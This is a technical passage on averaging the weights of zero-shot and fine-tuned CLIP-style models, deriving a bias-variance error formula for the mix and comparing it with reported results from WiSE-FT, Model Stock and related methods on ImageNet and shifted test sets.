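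Greater diversity also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, even when the members are equally accurate. Ramé and colleagues' experiments partly avoid this problem because their measure of diversity, the ratio-error, uses the correct labels, whereas covariance doesn't depend on which model is right.

Even a small locality error can change the prediction if the top two classes are almost tied.

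## Applying the decomposition to a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant

Ramé and colleagues' four-term formula requires identically distributed members, which a zero-shot model $\theta_0$ and the model $\theta_1$ fine-tuned from it are not. Repeating the fine-tuning with new labelled examples and new random choices changes $\theta_1$ but not $\theta_0$. Treating pretraining as random too would not help, because only $\theta_1$ has trained on the task, so the two models' mean predictions differ. The pair therefore has no single bias or variance to put into the formula. Wortsman and colleagues likewise distinguish their work from earlier work on averaging by noting that their two models have seen different data. DiWA avoids the problem by averaging only fine-tuned models.

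### The error of a two-model average

Our own derivation in this subsection adapts the steps behind Ueda and Nakano's formula to two members with different distributions and unequal shares. We hold the pretrained checkpoint fixed. We also ignore locality, so the averaged network's output is $(1-\alpha)f(x,\theta_0)+\alpha f(x,\theta_1)$.

Let $\bar f_1(x)$ be the fine-tuned model's mean prediction over all possible fine-tuning runs from this checkpoint. The two biases on an input are

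$$b_0=y-f(x,\theta_0),\qquad b_1=y-\bar f_1(x).$$

The error of the average, before squaring, is

$$(1-\alpha)b_0+\alpha b_1-\alpha\big(f(x,\theta_1)-\bar f_1(x)\big).$$

The last part averages to zero over fine-tuning runs, so its cross terms vanish when we square the expression. Averaging over the target then gives

$$E(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^2B_0+\alpha^2B_1+2\alpha(1-\alpha)C+\alpha^2V.$$

Here $B_0=\mathbb E[b_0^2]$ and $B_1=\mathbb E[b_1^2]$ are the mean squared biases, $C=\mathbb E[b_0b_1]$ is the bias product and $V$ is the variance of the fine-tuned model's predictions. The zero-shot model's error is $B_0$ and the fine-tuned model's error is $B_1+V$. For a classifier, we sum each product over the classes. In the example of the brown dog on grass, each model has a squared error of 0.72 and the bias product is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. With $V=0$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the formula gives 0.54,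 as before.

To find the best mixing weight, we collect the powers of $\alpha$:

$$E(\alpha)=B_0-2\alpha(B_0-C)+\alpha^2D,\qquad D=B_0+B_1+V-2C.$$

$D$ is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. It is positive unless they always agree, so the error is a parabola with its lowest point at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{B_0-C}{B_0+B_1+V-2C}.$$

The interpolation weight that minimizes error lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when $C<B_0$ and $C<B_1+V$, so the average can have lower error than both models only if the bias product is smaller than each model's error.

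Suppose $B_0=0.30$, $B_1=0.20$, $V=0.10$ and $C=0.10$. Both endpoints have an error of 0.30. The best mixing weight is $0.20/0.40=0.5$, which gives an error of 0.20.

| $\alpha$ | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.056 | 0.225 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

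Two models with equal errors always satisfy the condition unless they make identical predictions. The condition fails when one model is much better than the other and they make similar mistakes. If fine-tuning had reduced $B_1$ to 0.05 and $V$ to 0.02, with $C$ still at 0.10, the fine-tuned model's error would be 0.07. $\alpha^*$ would then be 1.18, so giving the zero-shot model any share would increase the error.

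### Choosing the mixing weight

Write $E_0$ and $E_1$ for the errors of the two endpoints. The best mixing weight is also

$$\alpha^*=\frac12+\frac{E_0-E_1}{2D}.$$

This version doesn't require separate estimates of bias and variance. $D$ can be estimated from unlabelled target inputs alone, but estimating $E_0-E_1$ requires labels, which can be noisy.

The best $\alpha$ depends on the target, but the labels used to choose it usually come from the source. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, follows the common practice of trying nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one that does best on source validation data. Fine-tuning usually helps more on the source than on a shifted target, so this procedure will tend to choose an $\alpha$ that is too large for the target.

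Choosing $\alpha$ instead of the optimum $\alpha^*$ increases the error by $D(\alpha-\alpha^*)^2$. If the two models have errors of 0.25 and 0.12 on the source and $D=0.15$ there, the best mixing weight for the source is 0.93. On the target in the example above, that weight gives an error of about 0.275 instead of 0.20. Missing the target optimum by 0.1 would add only 0.004. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the target, and leave the best value for a given target as an open question.

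### Bias can fall

Averaging identically distributed members leaves their bias unchanged. But here the bias of the average is $(1-\alpha)b_0+\alpha b_1$ on each input, and its mean square can be lower than either $B_0$ or $B_1$. In the example, the mean squared bias falls to 0.175 at the midpoint. It is lowest at $\alpha=2/3$, but the best mixing weight is 0.5 once variance is included.

The bias product is low if the two models err on different inputs, or if they err on the same inputs but favour different wrong classes. In the second case, they still share some bias if both give the correct class a low score. In regression, the biases can have opposite signs and cancel completely. This can't happen when the scores are probabilities, because the bias is never negative for the correct class and never positive for a wrong one, so $C$ is at least zero. Averaging the probabilities of two models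 with equal errors can therefore at most halve the error.

The total error depends only on $E_0$, $E_1$ and $C$, so it does not show whether averaging reduced bias or variance. If the example instead had $B_1=0.10$ and $V=0.20$, with $B_0=0.30$ and $C=0.10$ as before, both endpoints would still have an error of 0.30 and the midpoint 0.20. But the squared bias at the midpoint would be 0.15, higher than the fine-tuned model's 0.10, so the midpoint would improve on that model only because variance falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Telling the two cases apart requires several fine-tuning runs.

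### Variance and covariance depend on what counts as random

At the midpoint between the two models, the variance is a quarter of the fine-tuned model's, whereas averaging two independent fine-tuned models would only halve it. The variance is lower because the zero-shot model adds none when we hold its checkpoint fixed. All of its errors then count as bias, including those due to accidents of pretraining.

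The covariance is zero for the same reason: the zero-shot model never deviates from its mean. If pretraining is random as well, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta_0}\big(f(x,\theta_0),\,\bar f_1(x)\big),$$

where $\bar f_1$ now changes with the checkpoint. It will usually be positive, because a fine-tuned model inherits some of its checkpoint's errors.

The earlier kernel example with one training point shows roughly how large the covariance can be. Its random starting weights stand for a random checkpoint, whose output has variance 1 at the test input. If the test input and the training point have similarity $s$, the covariance between the outputs before and after training is $1-s^2$, which is 0.36 at $s=0.8$ and 0.96 at $s=0.2$. Far from the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model still makes almost all of the checkpoint's errors, so averaging the two helps little.

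Treating pretraining as random changes how the expected error of the average is divided into terms, but not its total. If accidents of pretraining account for 0.04 of the 0.10 in $C$, that 0.04 becomes covariance and the other 0.06 remains a product of biases. Removing the covariance would take more than one pretrained checkpoint, which weight averaging usually rules out for neural networks. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) analyses the use of several pretrained models in the linear case, where correcting a bias in them raises the variance and using more of them lowers it again.

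### How far apart the weights are

Let $d$ be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The averaged network lies $\alpha d$ from the zero-shot model and $(1-\alpha)d$ from the fine-tuned one, so the midpoint is $d/2$ from each. The curvature remainder for two models applies unchanged.

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $d$ from the zero-shot checkpoint, the midpoint between the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model is $d/2$ from each. For two fine-tuned models that each moved a distance $d$ from the same checkpoint, the distance to the midpoint depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the directions in which they moved. The two models are $2d\sin(\varphi/2)$ apart, so their midpoint is $d\sin(\varphi/2)$ from each. At 60 degrees, the checkpoint and the two models form an equilateral triangle, and this distance is also $d/2$. At 90 degrees, it is about $0.71d$.

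Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. In each layer, every run moved almost the same distance from the checkpoint, and every pair of runs was separated by almost the same angle. It follows that each run's movement has two perpendicular parts:

- a common part, from the checkpoint to the centre of all the fine-tuned weights, with squared length $d^2\cos\varphi$
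- a random part, from the centre to that particular run, with squared length $d^2(1-\cos\varphi)$

The random parts of different runs are also perpendicular to each other, so averaging $N$ runs divides the squared distance from the centre by $N$, just as averaging $N$ independent predictions divides their variance by $N$.

Jang and colleagues show angles only for individual layers, but we can estimate an overall angle from the distances they report. A single run lies 13.1 units from the centre, and the average of two runs lies 9.2 units away. The closest point to the centre on the line from the checkpoint to that average is 7.6 units away. The checkpoint is then about 13.6 units from the centre, by the geometry of right-angled triangles. The common and random parts are therefore about equally long, and the angle is about 60 degrees. This estimate is rough because the angle varies between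 layers. The angle is smaller for bias terms (the constants that neurons add to their inputs) and the final classifier than for most other weights, and it shrinks during training.

At about 60 degrees, the midpoint of either kind of pair is a little over 9 units from the pair's two ends, but equal distances do not guarantee equal locality errors.

### Adding the zero-shot model to several fine-tuned ones

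The bias is what distinguishes the two kinds of average. Two fine-tuned models with independent runs, including separate training samples, have an expected error of $B_1+V/2$, which is 0.25 in the main example. The midpoint of the zero-shot model and one fine-tuned model has an error of 0.20, which even an unlimited number of fine-tuned runs could only match. We can also mix the zero-shot model with the average of $N$ fine-tuned runs by replacing $V$ with $V/N$:

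| Fine-tuned runs | Error of their average | Best share for that average | Error with the zero-shot model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.57 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.62 | 0.177 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0.67 | 0.167 |

Jang and colleagues' own method, Model Stock, also mixes the checkpoint with an average of fine-tuned runs. It chooses the share from the angle alone:

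$$t=\frac{N\cos\varphi}{1+(N-1)\cos\varphi}.$$

This is the point on the line closest to the centre of the fine-tuned weights. Our $\alpha^*$ gives the same point if $B_1=C=0$ and squared distances in the weights replace squared errors. The common part then corresponds to $B_0$ and the random part to $V$, so $\alpha^*=B_0/(B_0+V/N)$. Statisticians call this kind of rule shrinkage. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) describes an estimator with the same form, which gives the mean of a labelled sample a share of $\omega/(\omega+\sigma^2)$ and a model's mean prediction the rest, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sample mean and $\omega$ is a parameter fitted to the data.

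Setting $B_1=C=0$ assumes that the model at the centre of the fine-tuned weights makes no errors. The rule therefore shrinks the zero-shot model's share to zero as $N$ grows, while its best share in the table above never falls below a third. The assumption may be reasonable on the source, but it is much less likely to hold on a shifted target.

Jang and colleagues give the same explanation for why mixing zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works. They argue that a fine-tuned model lies on the edge of a low-error region, and that moving it part of the way back to the zero-shot weights brings it closer to the centre. With an angle of 60 degrees, the closest point on the line between the two models is the midpoint, which is about 9.4 units from the centre, compared with 13.1 for the fine-tuned model.

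Their results support this explanation on ImageNet but not on the shifted test sets. The average of all 50 runs, which is practically at the centre, had an accuracy of 80.6% on ImageNet and 48.9% on five shifted sets. Mixing the checkpoint with two of the runs gave 80.3% and 50.4%, so moving 7.6 units from the centre towards the checkpoint helped on the shifted sets. An average of 50 runs has almost no variance from random seeds left, so the improvement probably comes from reducing errors that all 50 runs share. These errors may be true biases or may result from the one training set that all the runs used.

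Jang and colleagues also mapped the error on a plane through the checkpoint, one fine-tuned model and the centre. On each shifted set, the error was lowest at a point on the line between the checkpoint and the centre. That point was near the ImageNet optimum for ImageNet-V2 and much closer to the checkpoint for ImageNet-A. Our formula describes this line when $V=0$. The best point on it lies strictly between the ends if $C$ is smaller than both $B_0$ and $B_1$, and moves towards the checkpoint as the fine-tuned models' bias grows.

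### Reshuffling works only at the midpoint

The shuffling that made checkpoints from a single run identically distributed also works for this pair. Let $G=B_0+B_1-2C$ be the mean squared difference between the zero-shot prediction and the mean fine-tuned prediction. After shuffling, each of the two positions has:

- a squared bias of $\tfrac14(B_0+B_1+2C)$
- a variance of $\tfrac12V+\tfrac14G$
- a covariance with the other position of $-\tfrac14G$

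In the main example, $G=0.30$, so the squared bias is 0.175, the variance 0.125 and the covariance $-0.075$. The original formula for two members then gives

$$0.175+\tfrac12(0.125)+\tfrac12(-0.075)=0.20,$$

which is the correct error at the midpoint. The terms containing $G$ cancel.

With unequal shares, the order matters. If the first position has a share of 0.8, the shuffle is equally likely to produce a network that is four-fifths zero-shot or one that is four-fifths fine-tuned. The formula then gives the mean error of the two networks, which doesn't determine the error of either one. So Ramé and colleagues' original formula can describe this pair only at $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

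Even there, most of the example's variance of 0.125 is a fixed difference between two models that would remain however often we repeated the fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues' argument that variance grows as the target moves away from the source does not apply to this difference.

### A theory for linear regression

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* that averaging can help in a linear version of this problem. There is no locality error because predictions are linear in the weights.

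Pretraining is a linear regression on Task 1 with $n$ examples and many more dimensions than examples. The pretrained model has the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly. Fine-tuning uses $n$ examples of Task 2 and has two versions. One moves to the nearest weights that fit all the new labels exactly. The other adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared distance from the pretrained weights, as a stand-in for early stopping. Each task's true weights consist of a part common to both tasks and a random part specific to that task. Let $\zeta$ be the variance of each entry of Task 2's specific part, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in Task 2's labels.

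Write $X$ for the matrix of fine-tuning inputs, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of Task 2 inputs and

$$P_\lambda=X^\top(XX^\top+n\lambda I)^{-1}X.$$

This matrix describes how much of the difference between the pretrained weights and Task 2's true weights fine-tuning corrects. Without a penalty, it corrects the difference completely in directions that the fine-tuning inputs cover and not at all in the others. Hao and colleagues' Lemma 6.1 gives the error of the average on Task 2, with $\alpha$ in place of their $\tau$, as approximately

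$$\zeta\,\mathrm{tr}\big\{(I-\alpha P_\lambda)^2\Sigma\big\}+\alpha^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big\{(XX^\top+n\lambda I)^{-2}X\Sigma X^\top\big\}.$$

They call the first part bias and the second variance. Writing $I-\alpha P_\lambda$ as $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha(I-P_\lambda)$ and expanding the square turns this into our two-model formula:

| Term | Value in the linear model |
|---|---|
| $B_0$ | $\zeta\,\mathrm{tr}\{\Sigma\}$ |
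| $B_1$ | $\zeta\,\mathrm{tr}\{(I-P_\lambda)^2\Sigma\}$ |
| $C$ | $\zeta\,\mathrm{tr}\{(I-P_\lambda)\Sigma\}$ |
| $V$ | $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\{(XX^\top+n\lambda I)^{-2}X\Sigma X^\top\}$ |

The mixing weight that they call $\tau'(\lambda)$ is exactly our $\alpha^*$. Their Theorem 5.1 also uses the penalty $\lambda'=\sigma^2/(n\zeta)$. With high probability over the training inputs, it states that:

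- For $0<\lambda\le2\lambda'$, fine-tuning with the penalty has a lower error on Task 2 than fine-tuning without it, which in turn has a lower error than the pretrained model.
- For $0\le\lambda<\lambda'$ and $\alpha^*\le\alpha<1$, the average has a lower error on Task 2 than the fine-tuned model.
- For $0<\lambda\le2\lambda'$ and $\alpha^*/2\le\alpha<1$, the average has a lower total error on the two tasks than the fine-tuned model.

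The theorem assumes that the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Task 2 uses only some of the weak directions, and their number must be greater than $n$ but of the same order. Unlike fine-tuning, pretraining can then fit noisy labels almost harmlessly, because the noise spreads over a huge number of weak directions. The label noise and the difference between the tasks must be of similar size, and both must shrink as $n$ grows, but not too fast. The difference between the tasks must also be large enough, relative to the noise, for fine-tuning to be worthwhile.

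### Variance, regularisation and shifted data

Without a penalty, $P_\lambda$ is a projection, so $(I-P_\lambda)^2=I-P_\lambda$ and $C=B_1$. The squared bias of the average is then

$$B_1+(1-\alpha)^2(B_0-B_1),$$

which is never below the fine-tuned model's. Averaging raises the bias and gains only by reducing variance, as in the second numerical example above. The best mixing weight is $(B_0-B_1)/(B_0-B_1+V)$, another shrinkage rule.

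With a penalty, the table implies that

$$C=B_1+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda'}V.$$

The average can beat the fine-tuned model only if $C<B_1+V$, which means $\lambda<\lambda'$. This explains the limit in the theorem, since at $\lambda=\lambda'$ the best mixing weight is 1 and averaging no longer helps on Task 2.

For Task 2, Hao and colleagues' formulas do not support their view that averaging is more effective than regularisation. Within the approximation of Lemma 6.1, regularisation with penalty $\lambda'$ has the lowest Task 2 error of any method that adds a linear function of the new labels' residuals to the pretrained weights. Averages belong to that class, so none can do better. Averaging helps on Task 2 when the penalty is too weak, which may be common in practice, since $\lambda'$ depends on unknown quantities and trying another $\lambda$ requires another training run. Averaging at $\lambda'$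 can still reduce the total error across both tasks, because it undoes some of the forgetting on Task 1.

The theorem is less informative about distribution shift, because its only test distributions are the two training tasks. Task 1 is a shifted target for the fine-tuned model, but the pretrained model is already nearly perfect on it. Because $B_0$ is close to zero, so is the bias product, and the error of the average is about $\alpha^2$ times that of the fine-tuned model. The midpoint removes three quarters of the error that fine-tuning caused, but it never beats the pretrained model. Test sets such as ImageNet-R are a third distribution, on which neither model is nearly perfect.

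We can extend the linear model to such a target. Suppose the inputs change but the correct weights are still those of Task 2. Without a penalty, $C=B_1$ holds for any distribution of inputs, so averaging can reduce only the variance. If the correct weights instead lie halfway between those of the two tasks, then in the directions that the fine-tuning data cover, the pretrained model falls short of them by half the difference and the fine-tuned model overshoots by half. Their biases in those directions are equal and opposite, so they cancel at the midpoint.

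Hao and colleagues connect their model to neural networks by assuming the kernel regime. Real fine-tuning probably leaves that regime, and the resulting feature changes can alter the biases in ways the model omits.

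## Experiments that average zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues call their method of averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights WiSE-FT ("weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning"). For CLIP, they initialized the last layer with the caption vectors of the thousand ImageNet classes, so every fine-tuned weight has a zero-shot counterpart. In the main experiments, they trained all the weights for 10 passes through ImageNet, then tested mixing coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which required no further training. They report accuracies, so their results test the terms of the two-model formula only indirectly.

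### Where the best mixing weight lies

The results for a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, were:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | $\alpha=0.5$ | Best $\alpha$ | Accuracy there | $\alpha$ from parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 0.65–0.75 | 82.6% | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 0.70 | 73.2% | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 54.1% | 0.46 |
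| ObjectNet | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% | 0.40 | 57.7% | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% | 0.20–0.30 | 80.1% | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% | 0.25–0.30 | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% | 0.40 | 63.5% | 0.42 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.3 points on the shifted test sets. The equal average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights was more accurate than either model on all six test sets.

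The best mixing weight also moves as the formula requires. It is above 0.5 on the two sets where the fine-tuned model is better, below 0.5 on the other four, and furthest from 0.5 where the endpoints differ most. For the last column, we drew a parabola through the accuracies at $\alpha=0$, 0.5 and 1 and took the $\alpha$ at its peak, which is always within 0.06 of the true best value. This is only modest support for the formula, because the formula describes squared error rather than accuracy, and many smooth curves with one peak would give similar estimates, whatever mix of bias, variance and locality produced them.

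A parabola is symmetric about its lowest or highest point, so the midpoint beats the zero-shot model only if $\alpha^*>\tfrac14$, and beats the fine-tuned model only if $\alpha^*<\tfrac34$. Some of Wortsman and colleagues' other results fall outside this range:

- BASIC-L, a larger model of the same kind as CLIP, scored 84.1% on the five shifted sets without fine-tuning and 76.3% with it. The midpoint scored 83.4%, less than the zero-shot model. The best mixing weights were 0.10 to 0.20, with 85.0%.
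- On YTBB-Robust, which tests whether a classifier stays right across neighbouring video frames, the zero-shot model scored 95.8%, the fine-tuned model 66.5% and the midpoint 89.7%. The best mixture scored 96.0%.
- ALIGN, another model of this kind, scored 88.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning but 86.3% at the midpoint.

In all three cases, some mixture still outperformed both endpoints, but it beat the better one by less than one point. The recommendation to use $\alpha=0.5$ therefore depends on the endpoints being fairly close in accuracy.

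The amount of fine-tuning data matters for the same reason. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the last layer on one example per class, the zero-shot model was better than the fine-tuned one on average over seven datasets, and small values of $\alpha$ worked best. Larger values worked best with more data.

Averaging also improved accuracy on the source data. On seven datasets, the midpoint beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 98.6% to 99.3%, halving the error rate. The formula also holds for source data, so it allows such gains.

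A single $\alpha$ is a compromise between inputs as well as between test sets. In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) instead choose a separate share for each input. They collect training pictures that the zero-shot model gets wrong, and give the fine-tuned model a larger share when a test picture resembles them. They average predictions because averaging weights would require building a new network for every picture. They report higher accuracy on the shifted sets than with a fixed share, with no loss on ImageNet. In the title, they attribute the gain to lower variance, but a share that depends on the input can also lower the bias by favouring whichever model is right on that kind of picture, so higher accuracy alone does not show whether variance or bias fell.

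### Errors that all fine-tuned models share

If averaging with the zero-shot model worked only by reducing the variance of fine-tuning, it should do little for models with almost no variance. Wortsman and colleagues' last-layer experiments come close to that case, because they found that two last layers trained on the same data end up almost the same, so the random seed contributes almost no variance. Changing only the last layer also introduces no locality error.

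Averaging still raised scores on the shifted sets. For ViT-B/16, the zero-shot model scored 58.4%, the model with a fine-tuned last layer 57.2%, and the midpoint of their weights 61.0%. For the larger ViT-L/14, the scores were 73.4%, 72.6% and 75.9%. If the training set is held fixed, these gains must come from differences between the two models' biases. Some of that bias would count as variance if we treated the training set as random, but this part is probably small because ImageNet has over a million pictures.

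When Wortsman and colleagues trained all the weights of ViT-B/16, the midpoint was 4.9 points more accurate than the better endpoint, compared with 2.6 points when they trained only the last layer. We cannot tell from these accuracies how much of the difference comes from extra variance, larger differences in bias or the curvature of the network. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models. This too gave a favourable trade-off between ImageNet and the shifted sets, so the benefit does not depend on averaging weights.

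*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) mixes the weights of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, with those of two versions in which fine-tuning on ImageNet changed every weight. The search tries a few dozen mixtures of the three models and keeps the one with the best accuracy on a validation set. The score under distribution shift is the mean of the scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

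| Weights | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.3% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 78.2% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 78.4% | 41.9% |
| Average of the two runs | 79.0% | 43.6% |
| Model Stock (the two runs and the zero-shot model) | 79.7% | 48.9% |
| Search with ImageNet validation data | 79.5% | 47.5% |
| Search with ImageNet-Sketch validation data | 77.2% | 51.9% |

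Averaging the two fine-tuned runs gained 2.0 points over their mean accuracy on the shifted sets. If accuracy followed the $1/M$ rule, averaging an unlimited number of runs would gain only another 2.0 points, reaching 45.6%, still below the zero-shot model. Adding the zero-shot weights gained 5.3 points. We would expect these results if the fine-tuned models share a large bias that the zero-shot model lacks.

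The last two rows concern the choice of mixing weight. Searching with source labels produced a mixture that did well on ImageNet but scored 4.4 points lower on the shifted sets than the one chosen with ImageNet-Sketch labels. Validation data from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R gave shifted scores of 51.8% and 51.4%, almost the same as ImageNet-Sketch, so the benefit was not confined to the dataset that supplied the labels. The search can also move weights away from the zero-shot model, so it tests more than a single $\alpha$, but the direction of the result agrees with the formula.

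### How differently the two models err

Wortsman and colleagues used four measures of how much the zero-shot and fine-tuned models differ. The first compares their internal features, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares their class probabilities. The third is their rate of agreement, corrected for chance agreement. The fourth, prediction diversity, is the share of images that exactly one model classifies correctly, and it is directly related to the bias product.

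Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the two error rates and $P$ the prediction diversity. The share of pictures that both models get wrong is then

$$\tfrac12(e_0+e_1-P).$$

As with D'Amour and colleagues' runs, each prediction is a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, and the two models are treated as fixed. The product of the two models' errors on a picture, summed over classes, is 2 if both choose the same wrong class, 1 if they choose different wrong classes, and 0 if at least one is right. The bias product $C$ is therefore the share of pictures that both models get wrong plus the share for which both choose the same wrong class.

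For example, ViT-B/16 had mean error rates of 41.9% and 46.2% on the shifted sets. If prediction diversity were 25%, both models would be wrong on about 32% of the pictures, and $C$ could be anything from 0.32 to 0.63. Prediction diversity narrows the range of $C$ but doesn't measure whether the models' wrong answers agree, which determines whether averaging can correct a picture that both models get wrong.

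Wortsman and colleagues conclude that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make diverse predictions on ImageNet and on the shifted sets, although the models they compare share an encoder and differ only in the last layer. They measure this diversity against that of two last layers trained on separate halves of ImageNet. Lin and colleagues looked at which parts of a picture influence each model's prediction. In their examples, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models relied on different features, and the averaged network used a wider range than either. These examples are too few to establish how often this happens, but they are consistent with a low bias product.

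A shared checkpoint should raise the overlap between two models. Wortsman and colleagues tested a pair without one by averaging the predictions of zero-shot CLIP and EfficientNet-B6, which was trained independently. EfficientNet-B6 is about as accurate as the fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet (86.5%, against 86.2%) but less accurate on the shifted sets (62.3%, against 68.6%). Even so, an equal average of its predictions and CLIP's reached 75.9% on the shifted sets, only one point below the 76.9% from averaging CLIP with its fine-tuned version.

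The gain over the pair's mean accuracy was about 8 points with EfficientNet-B6 and 6 with fine-tuned CLIP. This fits the idea that unrelated models share fewer errors. But the two networks also differ in design and training data, and the EfficientNet-B6 result averages predictions, while the fine-tuned CLIP result averages weights. Combining CLIP with EfficientNet-L2, a stronger independent model, reached 78.8% but required running two networks.

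### Sensitivity to training settings

The variance term covers differences between fine-tuning runs, including those caused by their settings, and these differences can be large on shifted data. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. Comparing the learning rates on ImageNet alone would not reveal the larger difference.

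Averaging with the zero-shot model largely removed the problem. Wortsman and colleagues started from the model fine-tuned at the higher learning rate, which gave poor results on the shifted sets by itself. They could match or beat every other setting they tried, on both kinds of data, by varying $\alpha$. Lower learning rates, shorter training and a penalty on the distance from the zero-shot weights did not match averaging.

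In the formula, the midpoint between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights has only a quarter of the fine-tuned model's variance, so it should be less sensitive to fine-tuning settings. But the effect of the learning rate is partly systematic. Higher rates move the weights further from the zero-shot model, and averaging moves them back toward it. The error caused by a high learning rate counts as variance if we treat the learning rate as random and as bias if we treat it as fixed.

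One other method, an exponential moving average of the weights, matched WiSE-FT, and the two are nearly the same. Each training step multiplies the running mean by $\beta$ and adds $1-\beta$ times the current weights. If the mean starts from the zero-shot weights, they still have a share of $\beta^T$ after $T$ steps. The result equals WiSE-FT with $\alpha=1-\beta^T$, except that an average along the fine-tuning run replaces the final fine-tuned model. The moving average therefore smooths out fluctuations within the run and also keeps part of the zero-shot model.

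### Overconfident fine-tuned models

The two-model formula gives the zero-shot model a share of $1-\alpha$, but its influence on the predicted class also depends on the size of its scores. When the two models disagree, the combined prediction tends to match that of the model with the larger gap between its top scores.

For models with a fine-tuned last layer, Wortsman and colleagues found that this effect goes in the right direction. The zero-shot model had larger gaps than the fine-tuned model on the shifted sets and smaller gaps on ImageNet. When the two models disagreed and the averaged network at $\alpha=0.5$ matched one of them, it usually matched the zero-shot model on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. A fixed $\alpha$ can therefore act somewhat like a mixing coefficient that adapts to the input.

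Lin and colleagues found that a model with all its weights fine-tuned was much too confident, especially under shift, while the zero-shot model was well calibrated. They compared each model's average confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, with its accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 37% and its average confidence was over 70%. The earlier finding is consistent with this because it concerned a different kind of fine-tuning and compared the two models' score gaps, not confidence with accuracy.

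In their example, two models each have two invariant and three spurious votes. If the second model's encoder and classifier are both larger by a factor of $\lambda$, its votes count $\lambda^2$ times as much in the weight-averaged network. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $\sqrt5$, one vote from the second model outweighs all five from the first, which can then only break ties. With $p=0.9$, we calculate that the averaged network's accuracy falls from 97.3% to 93.5%, compared with 86.5% for one model alone.

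If the fine-tuned scores were simply $\lambda$ times too large, averaging them would amount to using a higher mixing weight,

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\alpha+\alpha\lambda}.$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, the fine-tuned model's effective share is 0.67. A lower $\alpha$ would correct this if $\lambda$ were the same everywhere, but the overconfidence is worse on shifted data. In the decomposition, confident mistakes raise the fine-tuned model's own error, $B_1+V$, and also raise the bias product wherever the zero-shot model makes the same mistake. Both effects count as bias or variance, so they also affect prediction averaging, although the factor of $\lambda^2$ is specific to weight averaging.

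Lin and colleagues' remedy, BANG (for "balanced averaging"), is to fine-tune with softer labels. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class, for example from 1 to 0.8, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup blends the labels of two pictures along with the pictures themselves. The results for ViT-B/16 on the five shifted sets were:

| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model | Averaged with zero-shot |
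|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6% | 64.9% |

The softer labels also improved the fine-tuned model, which could explain the gain even if confidence played no role. As a rough check, the formula gives the error at the midpoint as a quarter of the sum of the endpoint errors, plus half the bias product. If accuracy behaved like squared error, the fine-tuned model's 2.8-point improvement from using both methods would add 0.7 points to the averaged model. The actual gain was 1.9 points, so the rest would have to come from less overlap between the two models' errors or from a change in locality. For label smoothing alone, the same calculation predicts a gain of 0.1 points, and the actual gain was 0.9.

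Lin and colleagues got more direct evidence by dividing the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model by various constants before averaging. The best results nearly matched BANG without any new training. Choosing a better $\alpha$ for the ordinary pair helped much less, raising accuracy only from 63.0% to 63.5%.

### Language models

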